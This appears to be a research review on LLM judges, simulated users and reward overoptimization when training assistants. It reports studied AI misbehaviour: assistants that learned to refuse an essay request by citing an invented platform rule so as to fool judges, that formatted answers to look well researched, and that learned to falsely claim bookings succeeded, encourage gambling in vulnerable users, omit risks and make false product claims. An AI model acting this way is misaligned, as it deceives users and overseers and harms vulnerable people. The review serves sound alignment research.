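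The best predictor in these tests, by a clear margin, was a reward model that Ryan and colleagues trained on thousands of general choices from the same two sources. Without information about the individual, the 70B version reached 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding personas changed these figures by less than one percentage point. Most users in the test had only a handful of recorded choices, so this result may reflect scarce data more than how much people differ.

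In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked whether a judge can use a person's history when given the raw text. They used 2,830 questions that people had posted online, each with a list of the points the asker wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one reply that covered those points and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated both kinds as good answers in general, though the second kind scored a little lower. For coverage of the personal points, the first kind averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

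No judge chose the right reply more than 76% of the time in any subject area when it knew nothing about the user. Gemini-3-Flash, which had the best results, rose to 98–99% when it received the author's list. It could apply the user's wishes almost perfectly, so the difficulty lay in working out what they were. (The 76% is well above chance because some personal wishes coincide with ordinary good sense, such as advising an unhappy employee to talk to the boss.)

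Adding ten of the user's earlier posts to the input made the reward models less accurate than giving them no information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which paired questions with replies and never included a user's old posts. They then trained a planner, a model that reads the posts and the new question and lists the points this user probably wants covered. With the planner's list, the reward models consistently regained the lost accuracy and often did better than with no information. For Maria, the planner might turn ten old posts into "wants the dose first and asks about interactions".

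Raw history does not always hurt. When the researchers trained personalized reward models on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, adding a profile improved 12 of 15 results. The effect was mixed on a smaller Llama. A judge's input format is worth testing separately, because a persona that looks informative to a developer can lower the judge's accuracy.

### Overall and within-prompt correlation

A judge can agree well with people on average and still choose the wrong reply. Suppose the assistant drafts two replies to each of two questions from Maria. She would rate the drafts on pruning roses 8 and 9, and the judge gives them 9 and 8. She would rate the drafts on a drug interaction 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 4 and 3. Across all four drafts, the correlation between Maria's ratings and the judge's is 0.92, because both score the rose drafts high and the drug drafts low. But best-of-2 selection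 with this judge sends Maria the worse draft for both questions.

The overall correlation reflects both whether the judge can tell which prompts get good replies and whether it can tell which reply to a given prompt is better. Only the second ability helps best-of-n selection. To isolate it, a researcher subtracts each prompt's average from the scores before calculating the correlation. In Maria's case, this within-prompt correlation is −1.

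Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four comparable replies from Llama models, which GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100. The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept, but the correlation among replies to the same prompt was 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in the judge's.

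Landesberg then calculated the judge's recovery, which is its gain over a random choice divided by the gain from always choosing the best reply. If four replies have values of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice averages 0.74 and the best choice gains about 0.16. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, which in this example would be a gain of 0.03. It picked the best of four replies 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

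Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall figure was too optimistic for every judge, but better judges captured much more of the gain. Landesberg estimates that, in best-of-4 selection, a judge needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 to capture half of the possible gain and 0.76 to capture three quarters.

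These judges scored replies in general, with no persona, and were compared against a score stored with the data. Landesberg takes that score as given and does not say whether people or a model produced it. GPT-5.2's lead over the other judges would be less impressive if a related model produced the score. The figures are therefore more useful for understanding how selection depends on a judge's accuracy than for predicting how well any of these judges would serve a real person.

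The choice of test replies can also make a judge look better than it is. Landesberg's test set had a fifth reply to each prompt, written to be unhelpful. Including it raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling good replies apart. A developer testing Maria's judge needs candidate replies as similar to each other as the assistant's real drafts.

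Drafts from a single assistant may be even harder to tell apart. In a pilot with 24 prompts, Landesberg drew four replies to each from the same Llama model, had GPT-4.1-mini choose among them, and used GPT-5.2 as the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate, though best-of-n normally chooses among replies from one model, as this pilot did.

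Rescaling the judge's scores doesn't improve best-of-n selection because it leaves the replies in the same order, as does the Bayesian discount for noisy scores. When Landesberg rescaled the five judges' scores to match the reference more closely, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed. Rescaling would still correct the inflated ratings in the customer-service study for reporting purposes.

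### Ties and direct comparison

Part of GPT-5's poor recovery came from how it used the scale. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and two replies to the same prompt received identical scores 66.5% of the time. At least two replies shared the top score for 99% of prompts, so a random tie-break usually determined which reply was selected. When two replies differed in both score and quality, the judge ranked them correctly 67.6% of the time.

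A coarser scale should make this worse. RLPA trains the assistant with a judge that outputs only 0 or 1, so with four drafts the judge identifies a single winner only when it accepts exactly one. The same problem affects GRPO training, where the assistant learns nothing from a group of replies with identical scores.

Landesberg asked the judge to compare two replies directly instead of scoring each separately. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of the pairs, separate scoring had produced a tie although the reference favored one reply. When the judge compared these replies directly, it chose one in 97.9% of the pairs, and 78.5% of its choices were right. So the judge could often tell the replies apart even when it had scored them equally.

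This result overstates what a developer can expect. It comes from choosing between two replies, which is easier than choosing among four. Also, 500 of the 7,000 pairs include a deliberately unhelpful reply, and these pairs raise recovery.

When Landesberg had judges compare all six pairings of four replies, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery over 100 prompts fell from 26.2% to 12.3%, and the comparisons used 2.4 times as many tokens. GPT-5's recovery over 40 prompts fell from 79.8% to 68.6%, but its recovery on the main set was only 21.0%, so the absolute numbers from the small test mean little. In a separate analysis of 3,741 prompts, recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3% with direct comparison, but almost none of those prompts had a complete set of comparisons. Whether direct comparison helps seems to depend on the judge and the task, so a developer has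 to test it on the actual choice the system will make.

Averaging several of the judge's scores for each reply is another way to break ties. In a trial with 500 prompts, averaging five scores reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, which suggests the judge often had no good basis for choosing between the tied replies.

### Choosing among more candidates

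Gans's three-reply example showed that a larger n gives the judge more chances to pick an overrated reply. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with research agents, which search for information over many steps and write a report. The researchers took a sound piece of an agent's work and had a language model make copies, each with one small planted error. Two trained annotators confirmed that the error was only in the copy. A judge succeeded if it scored the original higher than the copy, so a tie counted as a failure.

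Even with one flawed copy to compare, the best of 14 judges succeeded only 45.7% of the time for reasoning errors, 54.5% for tool-use errors and 47.5% for errors in the final report. Some judges almost never noticed a difference, and Qwen3-32B succeeded in none of the reasoning tests.

The researchers then grouped the original with four to seven flawed copies, and the judge had to score it above all of them. Accuracy dropped more when the judge compared full records of the agent's work than when it compared final reports, which are shorter and easier to compare.

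The planted errors were objective faults, so this test does not measure taste. It still matters for a simulated user judge because Maria wants correct answers as well as pleasant ones. A judge that reads for tone and length may give an 8 to both of two drafts that differ only in the dose. Judging smaller pieces helped in the research tests. With a rubric, GPT-5.4 caught 37.1% of reasoning errors when it judged the whole record and 55.7% when it judged individual steps.

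Ma and colleagues ran best-of-16 with user-specific criteria. A very small assistant, Qwen2.5-0.5B, wrote 16 drafts for each question, and one of six reward models chose among them without seeing a profile. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored the chosen draft against the author's true list of points, serving as the gold judge, a stronger model that researchers treat as the truth in place of people. All six reward models raised the average score, from 0.14 for the assistant's ordinary replies to between 0.18 and 0.23 for the chosen ones, though scores stayed low.

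A reward model's accuracy on pairs of replies was a poor guide to how much it improved the drafts. Across six models, the rank correlation between accuracy and best-of-16 results was 0.26. InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest accuracy, about 54%, but its choices were the second best. Ma and colleagues correctly emphasize that their benchmark predicts these results better than two earlier ones and identifies the best reward model. With a correlation this low, though, a developer would do better to run the selection test directly.

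### Replies that a fixed test never includes

All of these tests use replies that existing assistants write. They can show that a judge overrates mentions of a garden, because current models mention gardens. But training can make kinds of replies common that no current model produces, and these tests can't show how the judge would score them.

A reward model that improves replies through best-of-n selection can still make an assistant worse when used for training. Ma and colleagues also used each of their six reward models to train the small assistant with PPO, without a KL penalty. The ranking of the reward models was almost the same as under best-of-16, with one pair of neighbors swapped, but the size and direction of the effect changed. Two of the reward models that had improved replies through selection lowered the assistant's gold-judge score from 0.14 to 0.09 and 0.08.

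## Training experiments in which a stronger model stands in for the user

Ma and colleagues needed scores from a separate, larger model to tell that two of their reward models had made the assistant worse. Most training experiments on overoptimization use the same design. Researchers train an assistant against one judge, save copies of it at regular intervals, and have a stronger model, the gold judge, score each copy's replies. The training judge stands in for the simulated user judge, and the gold judge stands in for the real user. If the training judge's scores rise while the gold judge's scores fall, the assistant is learning to score well with the training judge while its replies get worse, at least by the gold judge's standard.

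### Two curves for overoptimization

Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022 because human labels were too expensive. Their gold judge was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, always preferring the one it scored higher, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimized an assistant against each small model, by best-of-n or by PPO. The gold score rose at first and later fell. Two formulas fit the curves well:

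best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the average gold score, on a scale where the starting assistant scores 0 and one unit is a standard deviation of gold scores. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting assistant (Choi and colleagues use d for the divergence itself). α sets how much the gold score gains with distance before overoptimization takes effect, and β sets how fast overoptimization reduces that gain. Both are fitted to the data separately for each method.

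With α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling with 6 drafts raises the gold score by 0.74. The gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 drafts, where d = α/2β = 2, and falls to 0.75 with 22,000. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it reaches 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4 and falls to zero at about 55. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

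The best-of-n curve describes large optimization steps, but it has the same form as the law that Choi and colleagues derived for small ones, with α in place of A and −β in place of B. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 drafts, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and fell more slowly. More labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A larger assistant gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize faster. Gold scores for the 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter assistants peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

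The curves show what happens when a small copy of a judge replaces the original. The main limitation, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. If the gold judge overrates long answers, longer answers show up as an improvement on the curve.

### Weak and strong judges with the same criteria

The same pattern appears when chat models act as judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with a list of criteria for a good answer. A judge model decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same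 answers against the same criteria.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met, and counted a mark as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of wrong marks rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

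In a fixed test on the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only 10.3% of the medical criteria. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 10.3% covers all criteria and the 39% covers only new credits. Still, the difference illustrates how a fixed test can make a judge look more reliable than it is.

About 36% of the weak judge's wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion. If Maria's criterion were "names the interaction and gives the safe dose", the weak judge would accept an answer that only named the interaction. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but about one seventh as many. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the assistant trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the assistant trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

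The panel used the same criteria as the training judge, so it could not detect a decline in quality that those criteria missed. When strong models compared whole answers without any criteria, they preferred the assistant from before training, even when the strong judge had been used to train the new one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that they did so on 78.4% of prompts. The trained assistant's answers covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant.

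A persona could cause the same problem as an incomplete list of criteria. If it includes only that Maria likes short answers and gardening, a gold judge with the same persona will tend to agree with the training judge about brevity and gardens, but neither will have information about anything else she cares about.

### When the gold judge is wrong too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a more serious failure, in which bad replies raised the gold score. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 replies from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first and were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. The researchers then used each judge to train three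 assistants of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

On a fixed test, judges with and without reasoning looked about equally good. Krippendorff's alpha with the gold judge, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.88 for a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason and 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter judge that did.

The judges performed very differently in training. With the judges that did not reason, the assistants followed the pattern Gao and colleagues had found. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their gold scores rose to a peak and then collapsed. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either, nor did criteria that the gold judge had written for each prompt.

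With the reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, so the training succeeded by the experiment's own standard. The score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The researchers then inspected about 100 replies and found the same strategy throughout. For example, when a user asked for a 350-word essay on the habits of successful people, the assistant trained from Llama-3.1-8B refused, saying that a platform rule forbade writing essays. After the refusal, it added text that made the reply appear to be over, an invented rule against exactly this request, and a note praising the refusal. The gold judge treated the invented rule as real and gave the reply a 9. The judging instructions already warned against replies crafted to win a high score, and several stronger warnings did not help.

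The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. GPT-4.1 compared the Llama assistant's replies with those of a baseline model on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. The assistant scored 89.6% on the creative writing prompts, just below OpenAI's o3 and above Gemini 2.5, but only 39.1% on the hard prompts, which are mostly technical. A second Llama assistant, trained with a reasoning judge that compared replies in pairs, scored 90.8% on the creative writing prompts and 86.2% on the hard prompts. The assistants that started as Qwen models did not reach this level, so the outcome depends partly on the starting model.

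By contrast, assistants trained with reasoning judges that had not learned from the gold judge's written reasoning scored well with the training judge and badly with the gold judge. One interpretation is that a judge that learns to copy the gold judge's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so responses that fool it also fool the gold judge. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 was also fooled even though it had not supplied any reasoning.

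Liu and colleagues' result weakens an argument for the design. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which uses a gold judge to test a remedy for reward hacking, argues that a fixed bias in either judge is harmless because it shifts that judge's whole curve by a constant, so it cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. The gold judge's bias in Liu and colleagues' experiment was not fixed, because it gave high scores to false refusals, which became common only through training.

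If the gold score falls while the training score rises, at least one judge is wrong about the new replies, and the developer has good reason to stop trusting the training score. If both scores rise, the replies may be better, or they may exploit an error that the judges share. These experiments can therefore show that overoptimization happens and which kinds of judge delay it, but not that an assistant has improved for real people or at what point their satisfaction would peak.

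Shared errors are especially likely when both judges work from the same instructions, as they did in RLPA's final test.

### A sudden jump that a reference check exposed

A check that does not rely on a language model's opinion can sometimes catch what a second judge would miss. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case that arose by accident during 16 training runs, one for each combination of four models and four reward mixtures. In one run, the small model Qwen3-4B trained only on questions from the question-answering dataset HotpotQA. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it correct or incorrect.

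For about 400 steps, the model hardly improved. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct jumped from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that the model had not trained on. On HotpotQA, the share rose from about 30% to about 95%. The other 15 runs looked normal.

The sudden jump made Su suspicious, since learning facts usually takes time, so Su checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its significant words. On 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer, down from 8.0% before training. The model had not become more accurate by either of these checks. It had learned to lay out its answers so that they looked well researched. Su does not explain why the 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve.

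Su also ruled out random noise. GPT-4o graded the same SimpleQA answers five more times and marked between 32% and 34% of them correct each time, so averaging repeated scores would not have helped. Su then had GPT-4o rewrite answers in a more structured layout without changing their content. Scores for the models from the normal runs rose by 7 to 13 points, which suggests the judge generally favors this layout.

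The suspect model's score on HotpotQA fell by 4 points after rewriting. Su takes this as a sign that the model's style was already close to ideal for the judge. But its SimpleQA score rose by 10 points, which fits that explanation less well. When GPT-5 did the rewriting, its scores fell on both sets.

Su replaced the judge's long grading instructions with a five-line prompt and has not seen the problem in many more runs since. The new prompt may not be the reason, though, because 15 of the 16 runs with the old instructions were also normal.

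Checking the model's SimpleQA answers against the reference answers exposed the problem. Testing on new questions alone did not, because the judge was still the one the model had trained against. With a simulated user judge, there is no reference answer for whether Maria liked a reply, so the closest equivalent is to ask her.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) offers a partial explanation of why a flaw in a judge can go unused for so long. Training can reinforce a bad kind of answer only if the assistant sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. The paper defines exposure as the product of these two rates and the number of replies per training step. With 256 replies per step, a bad answer that the assistant gives 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. One that the assistant gives only 0.1% of the time but the judge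 always accepts has an exposure of 0.26.

One study fine-tuned a small model to occasionally give 14 kinds of worthless answer, then trained it on maths problems with GRPO, using seven different judges. The model began to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the kind of answer with the highest exposure spread first, while the kind the judge accepted most often spread first in only six. No kind with an exposure below 1.92 spread.

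The model exploited its judge only on hard problems. GRPO compares replies within a group, so a worthless answer that the judge accepts gets more credit when the model's honest attempts mostly fail. In a group of eight, an accepted reply has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted, but only about 0.5 if six are accepted.

The planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in most runs, and without them the model did not exploit its judge within 300 steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which flaw an assistant will exploit first than of how often exploitation happens. For Maria's judge, a developer could measure how often the assistant already mentions her garden and how much the judge overrates those replies. These measurements would not predict what happens later, because the assistant can switch to another bad answer that the judge accepts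 more often.

### Simulated user feedback as the reward

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained assistants on ratings from simulated users. A language model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, took the user's perspective and rated each reply from 1 to 10, whereas the judges described so far used general criteria. To imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the researchers trained the assistant on the top sixteenth of conversations as examples to follow and the bottom sixteenth as examples to avoid. They then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

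| Setting | Situation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking help | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | To say that the booking succeeded, or to discourage the user from booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
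| Politics | The user expresses an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The assistant was safety-trained and at first behaved well in nearly all of these settings, but it learned the harmful behavior within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters did the same.

Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging their gambling. The researchers therefore ran a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement. The personas described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The assistant learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

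In another version, half of the users were vulnerable and the personas differed only in favorite color, but the assistant still learned to tell the groups apart. When the personas and opening messages were identical, it used the rest of the conversation. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

Training an assistant with personas creates a particular risk that it will learn to treat one kind of user worse, because the personas give it the information it needs to do so. Average results can hide the problem. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a developer who reads 20 randomly chosen conversations has a two-thirds chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed the problem, since the assistant scored the same as before training. In its written reasoning, the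 assistant almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so reading that reasoning was no more useful for detecting the problem.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. First, they mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training examples. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved scores on the standard tests, which would make the assistant look safer than it was. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful replies before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

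No real people took part, and the researchers built the vulnerability into the simulated users, so the experiment cannot show how many people would reward such replies. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and users in the advice setting had good experiences after doing something harmful. The experiment does show that optimization can find a small group of users who reward harmful replies, if such a group exists.

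Users can be satisfied with an assistant that hasn't helped them. A customer who wrongly believes that the assistant has booked a flight may honestly give it a high rating, and a simulated user judge that predicts this rating would be accurate. *RLHS* (2025) reports a similar gap in a simulated marketplace where an assistant advised shoppers. When the assistant trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the shoppers' true utility fell, partly because the assistant made false claims about products, such as that one had 8K resolution. When the ratings came after a simulation of what happened next, utility improved throughout training. Simulating consequences can therefore help even if the judge predicts first impressions well.

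El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used something closer to a panel of simulated user judges. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personas, who chose between two sales pitches, campaign messages or social media posts. The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models on the winning texts, sometimes adding the simulated people's comments. On average, the trained models then won 53–55% of comparisons with their original versions. (In a separate test, human participants also favored one trained model's sales pitches.)

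GPT-4o checked the texts for problems such as false claims, and these problems became more common in nine of ten comparisons. The study's headline percentages are relative changes, and most of the absolute rates are small. The share of a Qwen model's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, a 57% relative increase, although the model's win rate barely rose. The largest relative increase was in its social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Disinformation in the Llama model's posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so pleasing the simulated audience did not always require more disinformation.

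### Training with an uncalibrated simulator

A simulated user can also do harm when it has no influence on the score. Wang and colleagues rewarded only the final result in maths and document editing, so their small assistant, Gemma-3-4B, could not earn reward by flattering the simulated user. Any damage, such as the fall in editing quality mentioned earlier, had to come from the conversations themselves.

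| Training | Maths accuracy (%) | Editing score (BLEU) | Tokens in editing (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 32.2 | 2.5 |
| Recorded conversations | 85.0 | 33.8 | 3.1 |
| Prompted simulator | 89.3 | 26.1 | 4.0 |
| Calibrated simulator | 91.5 | 34.6 | 2.3 |

Training with a prompted simulator improved maths but made editing worse and more long-winded. The average of the two scores rose slightly, from 57.3 to 57.7, so a developer who tracked only the average would have missed the decline in editing. Calibrating the simulator by fine-tuning it on example conversations more than recovered that loss.

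The difference plausibly arises because a maths problem has the same answer whoever asks, whereas editing depends on finding out what a particular user wants. Wang and colleagues observed that prompted simulators accept poor work and reveal the correct result too early. Training with such a simulator gives an assistant little incentive to learn to ask good questions. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' theoretical bound on the effect of unrealistic user messages.

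The drop in editing quality is large compared with the variation between the three repeated runs. However, the calibrated simulator's leads over the prompted simulator in maths (91.5 against 89.3) and over recorded conversations in editing (34.6 against 33.8) are within that variation.

The calibrated simulator also had an advantage in the final test because Qwen3-235B both produced its training conversations and played the test user, although Wang and colleagues describe those conversations as human behavior. The results therefore show that an assistant does better when it trains with a simulator that resembles the users it will meet, but not that fine-tuning makes a simulator similar enough to real people to produce the same gain with them.

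## Studies that put the trained assistant before real people

Almost all the results in the training experiments were scored by a model or against a reference answer. A few studies have tested the trained assistant with real people, with mixed results. In one, training against a role-played user raised the simulated score by 20 points out of 100 but left people indifferent. In two others, people did better with an assistant that had learned from simulated users.

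### One assistant, four simulated users

The most controlled of these studies is the one by Suh and colleagues. They took a single starting assistant, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and trained four copies of it with the same two rubric judges. Only the model that wrote the user's messages changed. All four simulated users ran on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

- **Basic role-play:** a prompt tells the chat model to act as a user with a certain goal, to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes.
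- **Real opening:** a real person's first message from WildChat starts the conversation, and the chat model role-plays the rest.
- **Real opening and personas:** the chat model also gets a randomly chosen style of behavior, such as impatience or careless typing.
- **Fine-tuned:** the researchers trained the model on the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations. It also starts from a real opening.

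Each training run took about 300 steps and 100,000 simulated conversations. The researchers kept the version of the assistant from the point where its score on held-out conversations levelled off.

The researchers recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid volunteers for research. Each participant picked a writing task from a list, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult, and first answered a few questions, such as who the audience was, to form a definite idea of the piece. They then talked to two unnamed assistants at once for at least five turns. At each turn, the participant saw the two replies side by side, chose one and explained why, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. The study compared three assistants in pairs, with at least 90 people for each pair.

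| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-play, against the starting assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the starting assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the basic role-played user raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that same simulated user. Real people showed little preference between the trained assistant and the one it started as. The interval allows for a small real gain, up to about five points above an even split, but a developer who saw the 20-point rise would have expected much more. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a clear gain with real people, though they still chose the starting assistant about four times in ten.

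Participants saw only the finished assistants, so the study can't show whether people's preference for the role-play-trained assistant rose early in training and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' curves, or never rose.

### Testing each assistant with the other simulators

Suh and colleagues also had every assistant talk to every simulated user, including one that no assistant had trained with. That simulated user learned from WildChat conversations from a different period and with different chatbots. The scores below are the judges' averages, rescaled to 0–100. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulated users are easier to please than others.

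| Simulated user in the test | Starting assistant | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with real opening | Trained with real opening and personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Real opening and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
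| Fine-tuned, never used in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The top row shows the scores a developer would see when testing each assistant with the simulator used to train it. The basic role-play assistant and the fine-tuned-simulator assistant score almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7, but people preferred the fine-tuned-simulator assistant in 57.3% of choices. The gap between the two is 9.6 points when the fine-tuned simulator writes the user's messages, and 9.8 points with the simulator that was not used to train any assistant.

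When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, scores fell as conversations went on, and they fell much faster for the assistant trained with role-play and a real opening. When the role-played user took its place, scores stayed flat because its tidy, cooperative follow-ups never got harder. This fits Wang and colleagues' result that errors in the user's turns add up over a conversation. The human participants also tended to favor the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator more in later turns, but with about 90 choices per turn, the trend is weak evidence.

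Testing with a better simulated user revealed only part of the problem, however. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the basic role-play assistant still beat the starting assistant by 12 points (72.9 against 60.9), but people saw no such improvement. The remaining discrepancy may come from the pair of judges, which the experiment never varied. It may also come from the difference in tasks, since the simulated conversations covered everything people ask chatbots and the human study covered only writing.

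### How much personas and size helped

The researchers tested only two of the four trained assistants with people. For the others, the evidence comes from WildBench, a set of 1,024 real WildChat conversations in which the assistant writes the final reply. Each conversation has its own list of about 11 requirements, and three models not used in training (from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) voted on whether the reply met each one.

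| Training | Requirements met | Win rate against the starting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Real opening and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

Suh and colleagues count persona conditioning among the methods that improve the trained assistant, but most of the gain they measured came from the real opening message, which raised the share of requirements met by three percentage points. Adding personas raised it by one more point. In a direct comparison, the persona-trained assistant won 51.0% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. The result was similar (52.2%) for a smaller assistant with 1.5 billion parameters. The personas may have helped a little or not at all.

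These personas were also very different from a description of Maria. They set a manner of talking, such as being in a hurry, asking side questions the assistant can't answer, or making a typing error in every fifth word. The researchers gave every conversation in a GRPO group the same persona, a precaution that would matter for any persona. GRPO compares replies within a group, and an impatient user leads to lower scores than an easygoing one, so mixing personas would have rewarded replies for being paired with an easygoing user.

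The assistant in the last row of the table was trained without a simulated user. It wrote the next reply to a real, recorded conversation, and the same two judges scored that reply. It beat all three assistants trained with role-play and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Suh and colleagues point out that WildBench favors this method because the test has the same form as the training. In the tests with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator stayed 0.9 to 2.2 points ahead. People never compared these two assistants, but on this evidence a developer with a stock of real conversations gains nothing from a role-played user and only a modest amount from a fine-tuned one.

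Using a bigger model to play the user helped only if that model had learned from real users. When Suh and colleagues replaced the role-playing model, which was given real openings and personas, with newer Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of requirements met went from 57.7% to 57.5% and 59.2%, both within the margin of error. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, it was 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. The 32-billion version gave a clear improvement over the 14-billion one, winning 56.8% of direct comparisons. They hypothesize that a stronger chat model writes more fluently without writing more like a person.

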